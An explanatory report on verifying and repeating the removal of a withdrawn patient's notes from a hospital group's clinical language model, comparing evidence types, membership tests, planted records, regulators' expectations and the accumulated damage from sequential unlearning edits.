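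The two reference adapters described earlier, each trained on a random half of the patients, are a better guide to when to stop editing than any of the formulas above. One of them never trained on the organist's notes, so the group can stop when the model gives "organ pipes" about the same probability as that adapter does. The group should then test the edited model with newly worded questions about the organist and with notes from the other patients who have lead poisoning. If either test fails, the group can keep the old weights and rely on output filters until the next retraining.

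At that point, the developers should discard the edited weights and fine-tune the published base model again, because errors from successive edits could otherwise accumulate. In its letter, the group should tell the organist that the edit lowers the chance of a leak while she waits, and that her data will be removed, as she asked, when the model is retrained.

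## Evidence of removal for regulators and clinicians

The church organist cannot check the hypothetical hospital group's claim that it trained its new model without her clinical notes. A regulator who receives her complaint will want evidence beyond the group's statement, and the clinicians who have to use the model may want it too.

The evidence the group must provide depends on what it promised. *Memorization Is Not Extraction* (2026) distinguishes deleting a record, which removes whatever the model learned from it, from erasing content, which prevents anyone from getting a certain text out of the model, whatever its source. The organist asked for deletion, but the checks in use today measure erasure. An edited model could stop producing "organ pipes" and still carry other effects of her notes, while a model properly retrained without them might produce the phrase because a newspaper once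 printed it.

The table ranks five kinds of evidence about the removal of her notes, from weakest to strongest. The costs use the earlier rough estimate of $8,000 for a full retraining.

| Evidence | What it can establish | Who can produce it | Cost for the group | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed statement | Somebody accepts responsibility for the claim | Vendor or hospital | A few hours of staff time | The signer may be mistaken or lying |
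| Recall and membership tests | Certain attacks find no trace of certain notes | Anyone with the notes and access to the model | Minutes of computing per batch | The test may have found nothing before the removal either |
| Planted fictitious records | The procedure removes records that the model had learned | Whoever prepares the training data | A few hundred extra notes per training run, and time to design them | Real notes may behave differently |
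| Comparison with a retrained reference | On the questions asked, the model behaves like one that never saw the notes | Whoever holds the training data and the weights | About $8,000 per reference | Too few questions, or badly chosen ones |
| Log of a retraining run | The notes were not in the data that produced the new weights | Whoever ran the training | Little beyond the retraining; $8,000 more to repeat it as a check | Copies that staff missed; a false log |

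### Statements and logs

A hospital that rents a vendor's model may get only a signed statement that a patient's data has been removed. The statement's value is mainly legal, since a vendor that signs a false one has broken its contract and perhaps the law. The US Federal Trade Commission has also relied on such statements, ordering Everalbum to confirm in writing, under penalty of perjury, that it had destroyed its face recognition models. A claim to have destroyed a whole model is much simpler than a claim to have removed one patient's data from it, so a hospital should at least insist that the statement name the model versions, the method, the date and the person responsible.

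A log is stronger evidence because someone else can check it. To make that possible, the developer needs the detailed log that X uses to replay a run, not just a list of the training records. An auditor with the same hardware and software could then repeat the run and compare the two sets of weights number by number.

An outsider who only reads the log has to trust whoever wrote it. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025), a survey of ways to verify unlearning, considers a dishonest developer who fully controls the training pipeline. Such a developer can alter the log or fine-tune the final model until it passes the verifier's tests. Cryptography can partly address this. In *zkUnlearner* (2025), the developer publishes codes that commit it to a specific dataset and model without revealing either. After a deletion request, the developer retrains and publishes a proof that the new model came from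 the same dataset minus the withdrawn records. These proofs take far more computing than the training itself, which probably rules them out for an 8-billion-parameter model at present. They also don't cover a line about the organist in her daughter's chart, which is properly part of the remaining data.

Inspecting a model's weights cannot establish whether a patient's data has been removed, because different datasets can produce the same weights. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2022 result by Thudi and colleagues that in some situations an auditor cannot verify unlearning even with the whole history of the training run.

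### REMEDI and the meaning of a low score

Membership tests, which look for signs that a model was trained on a given record, are the most common evidence in research on unlearning. The clinical benchmark *REMEDI* shows that they can be very weak evidence of removal.

The researchers took discharge summaries from MIMIC-III, an earlier version of the MIMIC-IV dataset, and kept only the parts that staff would have known at admission. They trained two small biomedical language models, BioLinkBERT and BioBERT, on 30,257 of these records to predict which of ten common diagnoses each patient had. They set aside another 1,500 for the privacy test. After an unlearning run, a simple classifier tries to tell the removed records from the ones set aside by the size of the model's errors. The membership score is

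score = 2 × |accuracy of the classifier − 0.5|

so 0 means guessing and 1 means perfect detection. The results for BioLinkBERT after removing 64 randomly chosen records were:

| Model | F1, new patients | F1, removed records | F1, remaining records | Membership score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.03 |
| Retrained reference | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.07 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
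| Gradient ascent with retain term | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.01 |
| Adversarial | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.07 |
| Adversarial, with important weights protected | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.01 |
| Bad Teacher | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| SCRUB | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.02 |

The adversarial methods train on distorted copies of the removed records. Bad Teacher trains the model to imitate a poor model on the removed records and a good one on the rest.

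The original model scored 0.03 before unlearning, meaning the classifier was right 51.5% of the time. The retrained reference, which had never seen the 64 records, scored 0.07. If the classifier judged 64 removed records and 64 others, guessing would give an average score of about 0.07. The low scores after unlearning are therefore not evidence of removal, because the test could not detect the records even in the original model. The likely reason is that the original model had memorised very little, since its F1 scores were only slightly higher on its training records than on new patients.

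Two labels in the table above differ from those in the paper. For this experiment, the paper labels the collapsed row "GA+R", its name for gradient ascent with a retain term, and the row that did not collapse "GA+". But its discussion states that plain gradient ascent collapses and that the retain term prevents this. Its results for 128 records are consistent with the discussion, since plain gradient ascent scores 0.06 on new patients and the version with the retain term scores 0.64. The paper's labels are almost certainly wrong, although its conclusion repeats them.

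The researchers consider SCRUB the best compromise between accuracy and privacy. It preserved accuracy, and for BioBERT it was the only method that stayed close to retraining up to the largest forget set, 5% of the data. But its results on the removed records don't look like forgetting. SCRUB raised BioLinkBERT's score on those records from 0.63 to 0.67, whereas retraining lowered it to 0.62. The same thing happened with BioBERT, and with both models when the researchers removed 128 records.

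### Checking the test against a retrained model

*Deletion You Can Check* (Gulati and Wunder, 2026) argues that testers should first try a membership test on a model retrained without the records. If the test does not perform at chance level on that model, testers cannot use it to judge any other model.

The researchers fine-tuned two general models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on 1,000 texts, then removed 200 of the texts by retraining. With scientific abstracts, the test gave an AUC of 0.47 for both retrained models, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. With books, it gave 0.12 and 0.26. A regulator who used the book test would have failed two models that had not trained on the removed books. The likely reason is that the removed books and the comparison books came from different collections. For one of the models, the researchers also drew both sets from the same collection, and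 the AUC moved from 0.26 to 0.52. The hospital group should likewise compare the organist's notes with notes of the same type, from the same hospital and years, that no version of the model has trained on.

An edited model then has to meet three conditions at once:

- The membership AUC must lie between 0.45 and 0.55.
- The model's error on the removed texts must move at least half as far as retraining moves it, while its error on the retained texts moves by no more than a fifth of that distance.
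- Perplexity on retained and new texts must not rise by more than 10%.

Gulati and Wunder tried various settings of three editing methods on the abstracts, and none met all three conditions. Four settings of one method, which alternates gradient ascent with ordinary training, met the membership condition on average, but only by damaging the model so badly that its perplexity on retained texts rose at least twelvefold. The thresholds are the researchers' own engineering choices, and a hospital would have to set and defend its own.

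In a control that vendors seldom offer, an ordinary update with 200 fresh texts moved the error on the "removed" abstracts 13% of the way towards the retrained model's error, although it removed nothing. A small change in error after an update is therefore weak evidence of removal.

These tests take little computing time once the references exist. On one graphics card, scoring a text took 0.03 seconds, and comparing two versions of the model on it took 0.07 seconds. Comparing them on the 300 or so notes from a batch of 20 patients would take about 20 seconds, or perhaps a few minutes with the group's larger model.

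### TOFU's comparison test

The best-known statistical comparison with a retrained reference comes from TOFU, the benchmark of 200 invented authors. Maini and colleagues trained models on 20 questions and answers about each author, then tried to remove 2, 10 or 20 authors. For every question about a removed author, they computed a truth ratio:

R = average of P(wrong answer | question)^(1/length) ÷ P(reworded right answer | question)^(1/length)

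The powers stop long answers from looking improbable merely because they are long. Suppose the question is what the organist was stripping paint from. If the model gives "the pipes of an organ" a length-adjusted probability of 0.5 and wrong answers such as "a garden gate" an average of 0.1, R is 0.2. A model that had never trained on her note would give the wrong answers at least as high a probability as the right one, so R would be around 1 or higher.

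The tester collects the ratios from the edited model and from the retrained reference, and draws a cumulative curve for each. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic is the largest vertical gap between the two curves:

D = max |F_edited(R) − F_reference(R)|

The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. Maini and colleagues count a high p-value as good forgetting, with 0.05 as the usual threshold. A model trained on all 200 authors failed this test, with a p-value of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹. All four editing methods also failed it when removing only two authors.

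A high p-value means only that the test found no difference, and small samples make differences hard to find. With 400 questions, the curves have to be about 0.10 apart for p to fall below 0.05, and with 40 questions, 0.30 apart. With three questions, p cannot fall below 0.1 even if every ratio from one model is higher than every ratio from the other. With one question, p is always 1, so if the group tested the organist's single note this way, any model would pass, including the one that was supposed to be replaced. *SALMUBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that link images with text, still treats a non-significant result as a sign that two models are "statistically equivalent".

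Writing 40 questions about one note adds less evidence than it seems to, because all the answers depend on how well the model learned the same few lines. An equivalence test would at least put the burden of proof on the developer. The group would set the largest acceptable gap in advance and require the whole confidence interval to fall within it, so a sample that was too small would fail. The group could also pool the notes of all 20 patients in a batch, but it should then report the result for the worst patient as well as the average, since the average could hide one patient whose notes the model still reproduces among 19 who left no trace.

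An early medical method already had the sample-size problem. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2023), in *A unified method to revoke the private data of patients*, introduced software called "audit to forget", which uses a membership audit to guide the training of a new, smaller model. They tested it on handwritten digits, tissue images, chest X-rays and autism data, but not on text. Their audit also produces a p-value, but a high value counts as evidence that the model did train on the data. For digits the model had never seen, the p-value was about 5 × 10⁻¹⁸ with 2,000 records, 0.07 with 100 and exactly 1 with a single record. A lone patient could therefore never get a clean result, even from a model that had not used their data. This error is safer than TOFU's, but the result is no more useful to the organist. Passing the same audit after removal is also less convincing, because the audit guided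 the removal.

Test results also depend on which answers are scored. Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, used gradient ascent to remove two of TOFU's fictional authors from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. When they scored reworded answers, the p-value improved from about 10⁻²¹ to 10⁻⁵, which is still a failure but looks like great progress. When they scored the original answers, the p-value was about 10⁻³¹, and in the examples they print, the model still gave those answers word for word. A hospital should therefore test the exact wording of a note. It should also test new wordings, because edits often fail on questions that the developer did not use during the edit.

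Cho and colleagues propose a measure that needs no list of right answers. They let each model write 100 answers to every question, then compute

FADE = average of log(p_reference / p_edited) over the reference's answers + average of log(p_edited / p_reference) over the edited model's answers

A value of 0 means that each model assigns the other's answers the same probability as its own. By this measure, many models were further from the reference after editing than before.

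A vendor may quote a good score on TOFU, a benchmark that uses invented authors, as evidence that it can remove patients' data from a model. *Unlearning Imperative* (2025) notes that the test applies only to models first trained on those invented authors. The score is therefore evidence about the vendor's method, but it doesn't show whether a clinical model still retains a particular patient's notes.

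All these comparisons require a model retrained without the patient's notes, and a hospital that has one should simply use it. Gulati and Wunder agree, and suggest retraining a few such reference models only to check a cheaper editing method, which the developer can then apply to later requests. Three reference models would cost the group about $24,000, half its yearly retraining bill. It therefore has little reason to do this, while a hospital that pretrained its own model has a much stronger reason.

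### Why the tester needs the deleted note

*Forgetting Similar Samples* (2026) describes a simple before-and-after check. The tester confirms that the model has learned a record, asks it a question from that record, applies the unlearning method and asks the question again. This last step uses the record that the developer was supposed to delete.

A hospital can partly avoid the problem because it keeps the organist's chart for her care and can take the wording from there, but a vendor that received only a training copy cannot. The CNIL suggests that people write test prompts from their own copy of their data, which works if they have a copy and the patience to try it.

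The group could instead block its developers' access to the training copy on the day the letter arrives, prepare the prompts, run the first test, and then delete the copy immediately. It would keep only the prompts until the new model has passed, which takes weeks if the model is retrained. An edited model is harder to handle because, as Cho and colleagues warn, suppressed information can return after later changes to a model. The group would have to repeat the test after every update, and so keep quotations from the organist's note for as long as it used the edited weights.

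### Planting fictitious patients

Fictitious patients avoid the privacy problem, since the tester can keep their notes without holding any real person's data. They also solve the problem in *REMEDI*, because the developer can confirm that the model learned the notes before removing them.

In *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* (2026), researchers generated 5,000 artificial patient records, then added 100 others with made-up identities, each with an invented drug name such as "Mabsartinib". They included each of the 100 records 1, 4, 16, 32 or 64 times, depending on which of five groups it was in. A hospital using this method should plant harmless code numbers instead of drug names, because a model that has learned an invented drug might recommend it.

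Suppose the group gives 40 fictitious patients a random four-digit code each and includes them in its next training run. Testers can rank the 10,000 possible codes by the probability that the model gives them and compute each patient's exposure:

exposure = log₂(10,000) − log₂(rank of the true code)

A code that ranks first has an exposure of 13.3, and one in the middle has an exposure of 1. The group then "withdraws" 20 of the patients and handles them exactly like real ones. If the removal works, their exposure should fall from, say, 11.7 to about 1, while that of the other 20 stays high, which shows that the test still works on the new model. *SMS* (2025) proposes tying a marker to each person's own data before training, so that the owner can check that it is there before the removal and gone afterwards.

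Only the developer or the holder of the data can plant records, so an outside auditor has to be involved before training starts. A dishonest developer who knows which records are fake could carefully remove those and ignore the real patients. *Synthetic EHR Generators Should Be Audited Like LLMs* (2026) points out that recovering a planted label proves that the model linked the label to a particular patient, but not that anyone could extract that patient's diagnoses.

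The results also depend heavily on how the developer plants the records. In *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026), Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to rewrite emails and planted four-digit codes in some of them. When the code was visible in the draft, the model learned to copy it and hardly memorised it, even after many repetitions. When the code appeared only in the rewritten email, the model had to produce it unaided and often memorised it. If the developer trains a model to turn notes into summaries and plants a code in both, the test will probably find nothing even before the removal, so the code has to be in the summary alone.

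Detection also depended on the other planted records. Codes that appeared twice were clearly detectable when the same training data held other codes repeated up to 64 times, but exposure was no better than chance when every code appeared only twice. Codes that appeared late in training left a stronger signal. The group should therefore spread its fictitious patients across the run and vary the number of copies. Even then, a low reading for the fictitious patients would not show that the model had forgotten a real patient with ten days of near-identical notes.

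### What regulators and clinicians accept

No regulator, standards body or court appears to have set a test for whether a model's weights are free of a patient's data. Porter and colleagues say there is no agreed "unlearning test set". In their reading, the EU AI Act and the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance on planned model changes contain general duties, such as logging and setting acceptance criteria in advance, but no concrete standard for removal. They describe two general frameworks, ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI risk framework from the US standards agency NIST, as templates for governance, and say that benchmarks specific to healthcare remain undeveloped.

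European privacy regulators come closest, although the CNIL's advice on retraining and querying a model gives no passing score. The EDPB lists the evidence that regulators should look at when a controller claims that its model is anonymous. This is a different claim from having removed one patient, but a regulator would probably ask for similar documents:

- the data protection officer's advice and any impact assessment
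- the attacks that the developer considered, and the measures it took against them
- reports of who tested the model, when, how and how thoroughly, with the results
- what the developer told hospitals and patients about the remaining risk

The board adds that passing a test against well-known attacks is evidence only that the model resists those attacks. Regulators may accept less testing for a model that only employees can access than for a public one. If a regulator cannot confirm from the documents that the measures worked, it may conclude that the controller has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance. A hospital without records could therefore be found non-compliant even if its model retains no data from patients who withdrew consent.

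There also seems to be no published study that asks clinicians what evidence of removal would satisfy them. Porter and colleagues' advice to give clinicians release notes is expert opinion, and nobody has tested it with clinicians. *Training AI Models for Aesthetic Facial Evaluation*, a 2026 medical review, says that unlearning techniques are not yet validated for governing medical AI. Most clinicians probably care less about whether the organist's notes are gone than about whether the new model makes different mistakes, and none of the evidence in this section shows whether it does.

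### Is a documented retraining enough?

One view is that a hospital needs no further tests if it can document its retraining. A log shows directly that the training left out the patient's notes. Outcome tests are weaker evidence and can wrongly reject or pass a model. Gulati and Wunder's book test rejected properly retrained models, and the test in *REMEDI* could not have caught a badly retrained one. Outcome tests also require the hospital to keep quotations from notes that it promised to delete.

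The reason to test as well is that people make mistakes. A log identifies notes by their codes, so it would not show a generated question that had lost its code, or the line in the daughter's chart. Somebody might load the wrong adapter at one of the hospitals, or start training from old weights. Porter and colleagues say that hospitals without good lineage tools cannot credibly show they have fully honoured a request.

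The case for testing is stronger for now because hospitals keep such poor records of their own data. But the log should remain the proof of removal, with the test serving as a warning that some data may remain. If the new model continues "stripping lead paint from" with "organ pipes" 3% of the time, the group has a 95% chance of seeing that phrase at least once in 100 tries. Seeing it often would be a good reason to search for a copy that staff had missed. If it never appeared, that would add a little confidence to a sound log but would not make up for a poor one.

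Edited weights have no such log, because the original model was trained on the notes. The group would have to rely on outcome tests alone. It would need a retrained reference model to show what a good result looks like, planted records to check that the test works, questions that were not used in the edit, and a new round of tests after every update. This would cost more than the group saved by not retraining.

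### An evidence file for one request

The group could keep one file per patient and copy most of each one from the batch file. All the details in this example are invented.

| Part of the file | Entry for the organist |
|---|---|
| Request | Letter received 4 May. She wants no future training and removal of past learning. Staff may still use the model in her care. |
| Where her data was | 14 notes and 35 derived questions and answers in the March extract; adapters 4, 5 and 6 |
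| Deletion from the dataset | Notes and derived examples deleted. Exclusion list applied at extraction and again before training. |
| Retraining | Adapter 7, trained from the published base model. Fingerprints (short codes computed from a file, which change if the file does) of the extract, script, base model and new weights. One developer ran it and another checked the log. |
| Recall test before | Adapter 6 completed the test phrase in 30 of 100 attempts |
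| Recall test after | Adapter 7 did so in 0 of 100. Its probability for the phrase was 0.1%, the same as in a reference adapter that never trained on her notes. |
| Planted patients | Median exposure of the 20 removed: 11.7 before, 1.1 after. Of the 20 kept: 11.5 before, 11.6 after. |
| Not covered | Anything the base model's developer collected about her; research already published |
| Release | Adapter 7 in use at every hospital from 20 July. Adapters 4 to 6 and their backups deleted 3 August. |
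| Sign-off | Names of the approving committee and the data protection officer; copy of the letter to the patient |

A regulator would need the whole file. Clinicians need only a line or two in the release note, without the organist's name, saying that the group retrained the model after 20 withdrawals and giving the results of the safety checks. The organist should get a plain letter with the dates, the test result and what the removal does not cover.

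The group should not keep the old adapters as extra evidence. Gulati and Wunder found that someone with the weights from before and after a removal can compare them and pick out the removed records with an AUC above 0.99. If about one record in 100 had been removed, between 37% and 79% of the flagged records would be ones that had been removed. With 20 patients out of 200,000 and the same error rates, that would fall to 4% at most, so an insider could not simply list everyone who had withdrawn. But an insider who already suspected that a particular colleague had withdrawn would have a good chance of confirming it.

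The file refers to "the test phrase" rather than quoting it because the phrase would identify her to anyone in her town. The testers should store the prompts separately and destroy them on the day the old adapters are deleted.

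## How repeated deletions affect clinical reliability

The hypothetical hospital group's evidence file covers one batch of withdrawals. With a batch every two months, the group will process 30 in five years, and clinicians will rely on every model it releases. Editing the weights can damage what the model learned from other patients, and each edit starts from weights that earlier edits have already changed. Losing the withdrawn patients' data can also make the models worse, even if the group retrains from scratch every time.

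Researchers tested most of the methods described so far on a single removal. *SoK*, a survey of unlearning for language models (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), lists successive removal requests among the practical problems holding back wider use.

### Editing damage and data loss in the same experiment

*Mitigating algorithmic unfairness arising from forgetfulness of medical records* is the closest thing to a long-run test on clinical models, and it measures both problems. The researchers trained small neural networks on hospital data, then removed 10% of the training patients in steps of 1%, each time editing the model from the previous step. For comparison, they retrained models without the removed patients.

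One task used blood tests and vital signs from 215,652 patients at four English NHS trusts to predict whether someone arriving at an emergency department had COVID-19. The other tasks used American intensive care records. The AUC is the chance that the model assigns a higher risk to a patient with the condition than to a patient without it.

| Task | Original | Retrained without 10% | Gradient ascent | SCRUB | The study's own method |
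|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, four NHS trusts | 0.907 | 0.905 | 0.751 | 0.837 | 0.855 |
| Death in intensive care, many hospitals | 0.853 | 0.847 | 0.747 | 0.784 | 0.811 |
| Shock within four hours, many hospitals | 0.862 | 0.856 | 0.749 | 0.773 | 0.801 |
| Death in intensive care, Boston | 0.870 | 0.856 | 0.791 | 0.805 | 0.824 |

Retraining without a tenth of the patients lowered AUC by at most 0.014. Ten rounds of gradient ascent lowered it by 0.079 to 0.156, and even the best editing method lowered it several times as much as retraining did. Testing only after the first round would have missed most of this decline, because gradient ascent had lowered AUC by only 0.015 to 0.039 at that point.

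The early edits were also incomplete. After the first step, a membership test could still identify the patients removed by gradient ascent, with an AUC between 0.64 and 0.78 on these four tasks. After ten steps, the test performed close to chance, but by then the models had lost much of their accuracy. The researchers suggest that an edit large enough to hide the removed patients also disrupts what the model learned from everyone else.

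The retraining column is reassuring on average for the hospital group, which expects to lose the data of 0.3% of its patients in five years, not 10%. The editing columns are harder to apply because the networks tested read tables of measurements instead of text, and the one for intensive care has only about 20,000 weights. Nobody appears to have published a test of repeated deletions on a clinical language model, so the evidence on language models comes from tests on general text.

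### How one edit disturbs another

Take one layer of a model, with weights W, which turns an input x (the list of numbers passed up from the layer below) into Wx. An editing step on a new patient's note changes the weights by −η δ x_newᵀ, where δ is the change in output that the step is trying to oppose. The same step changes the layer's response to an earlier patient's note by

−η δ (x_new · x_old)

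The dot product in brackets is large when the two inputs are alike. Suppose each input has only two numbers, and the organist's note produces (1, 0) while the new patient's produces (0.8, 0.6). Their dot product is 0.8, and the dot product of the new patient's input with itself is 1. The edit therefore changes the model's response to the organist's note 80% as much as its response to the new patient's note. This could restore some of what the group had removed for the organist, or it could suppress her note more than the group intended, along with everything it has in common with other people's notes.

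In *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections*, Belieni, Erthal and colleagues (2026) tested repeated deletions on TOFU, a benchmark of 200 fictional authors. They removed ten authors from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model in five requests of two authors each. The utility score combines the model's answers about the remaining fictional authors, real authors and world facts.

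| Method | Utility after request 1 | After request 3 | After request 5 | Forgotten tokens still matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 0.599 | 0.599 | 0.599 | 97% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.524 | 0.288 | 0.159 | 30% |
| Gradient ascent with projection | 0.526 | 0.493 | 0.461 | 63% |
| NPO | 0.584 | 0.535 | 0.496 | 63% |
| NPO with projection | 0.575 | 0.560 | 0.532 | 56% |
| Training the model to decline | 0.562 | 0.040 | 0.037 | 49% |
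| The same, with projection | 0.499 | 0.483 | 0.465 | 59% |
| O3 | 0.598 | 0.597 | 0.576 | 84% |
| ALKN | 0.534 | 0.018 | 0.004 | 6% |

All the methods did little harm to the model at the first request, but some failed after later ones. Training the model to decline questions about removed authors looked better than gradient ascent after one request but was useless after three, presumably because the model had started to decline almost everything.

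The last column shows how many tokens of the forgotten answers the model still got right after request 5. It is hard to say how low this figure should be, because the study has no retrained model for comparison, and such a model would also guess many common words correctly.

O3 (unrelated to OpenAI's model) kept nearly all its utility because it never changes the base model. It trains one adapter on all the deletions, and a detector sets how strongly the adapter applies to each question, based on how closely the question resembles the removed data. If the detector misses a question, the original model answers it. The overlap between the answers O3 wrote and the forgotten answers fell from 0.83 to 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1, but O3 still matched 84% of the forgotten answers' tokens. A hospital using O3 would still be running a model that contains every withdrawn patient's data, with a filter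 in front of it.

### Protecting earlier deletions

The projection in the table is the study's own method, Continual Orthogonal Projection (COP). After each request, the software runs the removed text through the model, finds the main directions that the inputs to each layer point in, and stores them as the columns of a matrix V. In later requests it replaces the gradient G with

G_projected = G (I − VVᵀ)

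This subtracts the part of each update that would change the response to the stored directions. In the two-number example, V holds the organist's direction, (1, 0), so the new patient's input keeps only its second part, (0, 0.6). The edit now has no effect on the organist's note, but its effect on the new patient's note drops from 1 to 0.36. If both notes had produced the same input, nothing would be left of the update, and that layer could not help the model forget the new patient.

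The study's larger model, with 3 billion parameters, shows the same trade-off. After five requests, NPO had a utility of 0.571 with projection and 0.456 without it, but projection also increased the overlap between the model's answers about the removed authors and the original answers from 0.21 to 0.33.

A layer can also run out of directions. One that takes in 4,096 numbers has 4,096 independent directions, and in these tests each request could use up to 256. If every batch used all 256, the layer would be full after 16 batches, or two years and eight months on the group's schedule. The group could fit 30 batches by limiting each to 136 directions, but the discarded directions would lose their protection. Clinical notes might cause problems sooner, because they share so much wording that a new patient's inputs could lie mostly within directions the software has already stored.

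Belieni and colleagues acknowledge that their runs only approximately met the conditions for exact protection. They used one random seed and did not try to recover the removed text through further training or extraction attacks. They advise against treating COP as certified deletion. A hospital would also have to keep V, which comes from the notes of people who withdrew, for as long as the edits continue. V holds no readable text, but the hospital would have to check whether anyone could reconstruct a note from V before telling patients that it had deleted everything.

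### Why similar requests compound the damage

*Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning* (Wuerkaixi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways a model deteriorates. In "accumulative decline", each removal reduces the model's utility somewhat, and the losses add up. In "cascading degradation", an earlier removal has already partly erased the data that the next one targets, but the developer still applies a full-strength edit.

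One experiment used NPO with a retain term to remove five groups of TOFU's fictitious authors in sequence. By the time the researchers reached a new group, the model's probabilities for that group's answers had already dropped substantially. The researchers then removed each group separately, starting from the original model and stopping at a similar level of forgetting. Sequential removal reduced utility more than separate removal, and the difference grew with each request.

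Suppose two of the hospital group's lead poisoning patients withdraw consent two months apart. The first edit weakens the link between stomach cramps and lead poisoning, including the part the model learned from the second patient. The second edit should then do less, but running a fixed number of steps doesn't adjust for that. NPO's built-in brake, which compares the current model with the original, may not help either, because it resets with each request if the developer treats the already edited model as the original.

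Wuerkaixi and colleagues' own method, ALKN, is meant to prevent both problems. It first trains a copy of the model further on the data to be removed, then subtracts the resulting change from the weights:

θ_new = θ − λ (θ_copy − θ)

During the extra training, ALKN sets easier targets for text the model has partly forgotten, steers each request towards different weights, and takes smaller steps on weights that earlier requests changed. In the researchers' tests on the small model Phi-1.5, utility with ALKN fell from 0.524 to 0.453 over five requests, compared with 0.184 for NPO with a retain term.

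When Belieni and colleagues tested ALKN, utility fell to 0.004, a very different result from that of Wuerkaixi and colleagues. Belieni and colleagues removed ten authors rather than 20, so removing more authors can't explain the difference. They also used a different model and say they tuned every method for its best balance of forgetting and utility. They argue that changing different weights for each request doesn't keep the effects separate, because every input still passes through the whole network. Tuning might explain the rest of the difference. A hospital cannot safely choose an editing method from either paper's ranking and would have to test a sequence of removals on its own model.

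### Hundreds of requests in a row

In *FIT to Forget*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) ran the longest test, with up to 300 deletion requests on models of up to 14 billion parameters. They used 600 synthetic texts with personal, copyrighted or harmful content. Their score for retained knowledge is 1 when the model does as well on the remaining texts as a model trained only on those texts, and it falls if the model does better or worse. The table gives results for Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, the size the hospital group uses.

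| Method | Retained knowledge after 60 requests | After 180 | After 300 | General exam (MMLU) after 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without the removed texts | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 66.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 24.4 |
| NPO | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 58.4 |
| NPO with KL term | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 61.2 |
| ALKN | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 62.2 |
| O3 | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.63 | Not tested |
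| FIT | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 65.6 |

A hospital group that tests an edited model on medical exam questions could fail to notice that the model has lost what the group fine-tuned it to learn. After 300 requests, NPO's model still scored 58 on the exam, although it had lost nearly all its retained knowledge of the fine-tuning texts. FIT's model scored almost the same as the reference, but its retained knowledge had fallen to 0.71.

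FIT skips passages that closely resemble text it has already removed, chooses a gentler or harsher editing method for each request, and changes only the quarter of the layers that matter most for that request. Of these three steps, choosing the method had the largest effect. Without it, retained knowledge fell to 0.07 after 300 requests.

FIT skips passages that resemble earlier deletions, which addresses a problem that hospitals would certainly have. Every withdrawn patient's chart contains phrases such as "Allergic to penicillin", and if each edit lowers their probability slightly, it will approach zero. Before skipping a similar passage, FIT checks whether it still affects the model's error on the request, so that it doesn't skip a new patient's name just because the sentence around it is familiar. But to make the comparison, a hospital would have to keep either the withdrawn patients'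 text or numbers computed from it. It would also have to explain to a new patient why it had left parts of her notes out of the edit.

Tang and Khanna (2026), in *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning*, removed news articles from a 7-billion-parameter model in four consecutive requests. Between the first and fourth requests, the model lost 37.1% of the knowledge it was supposed to retain when the unlearning method was SimNPO. Tang and Khanna's addition, which moves the model's internal representation of removed text away from that of retained text, cut the loss to 3.0%, but its forgetting score fell from 0.84 to 0.60 over the four requests, while SimNPO's rose.

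A weaker setting of the same addition preserved about as much knowledge as SimNPO after one deletion request (0.473 versus 0.475). After three requests, its score had fallen to 0.103, while SimNPO's was still 0.414. A hospital that tested either method only after the first request would have learned almost nothing about how it would perform after the third.

### How small losses multiply

If each edit removes a fraction r of the utility that remains, then after k edits

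utility = starting utility × (1 − r)^k

A model that loses 3% of its remaining utility with each edit keeps about 54% of its original utility after 20 edits. The table shows how strongly the result depends on r.

| Loss per edit | Left after 5 edits | After 20 | After 30 (every two months for five years) | After 60 (monthly for five years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.5% | 98% | 97% | 94% |
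| 1% | 95% | 82% | 74% | 55% |
| 3% | 86% | 54% | 40% | 16% |

A loss of 3% per request is realistic for the published tests. In Belieni and colleagues' smaller model, NPO lost an average of 3.7% per request without projection and 2.3% with it. But each of those requests removed 1% of the authors, while one of the hospital group's batches covers 0.01% of its patients. The group might therefore lose much less per edit, though nobody has measured how the loss shrinks as requests get smaller.

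Real losses are also less regular than the formula predicts. NPO lost 1% at the fourth request and 6% at the fifth, and gradient ascent lost 38% at the third alone. Small losses on earlier requests don't guarantee a small loss on the next.

For a model to keep 95% of its utility through 30 edits, each edit could reduce utility by only 0.17%. The group would not detect a loss that small, because if a model answers 90% of 1,000 test questions correctly, chance alone moves the score by about one percentage point between question sets. Each edited model could seem as good as the previous one while performance slowly declined, so the group would also have to compare each model with the original.

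### Starting again from the original weights

The group could avoid a chain of edits by returning to the original model for each batch and removing everyone who has withdrawn so far in a single edit. The experiment by Wuerkaixi and colleagues suggests that this would do less harm. Xu and colleagues found that one removal by gradient ascent barely affected Llama 3, while a series of them ruined it within 25 requests. But a single large edit can also do harm. In the AMNESIA study, removing hundreds of cancer patients from the model made it perform worse on the remaining patients.

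The computing would be affordable. On the earlier estimate of $5 for 20 patients, the thirtieth edit would cover 600 patients and cost about $150, and all 30 would cost roughly $2,300. The obstacle is that the group would have to keep the notes of every patient who had withdrawn, plus the original weights trained on them, for the whole five years, even though it promised those patients that it would delete the training copy within a month.

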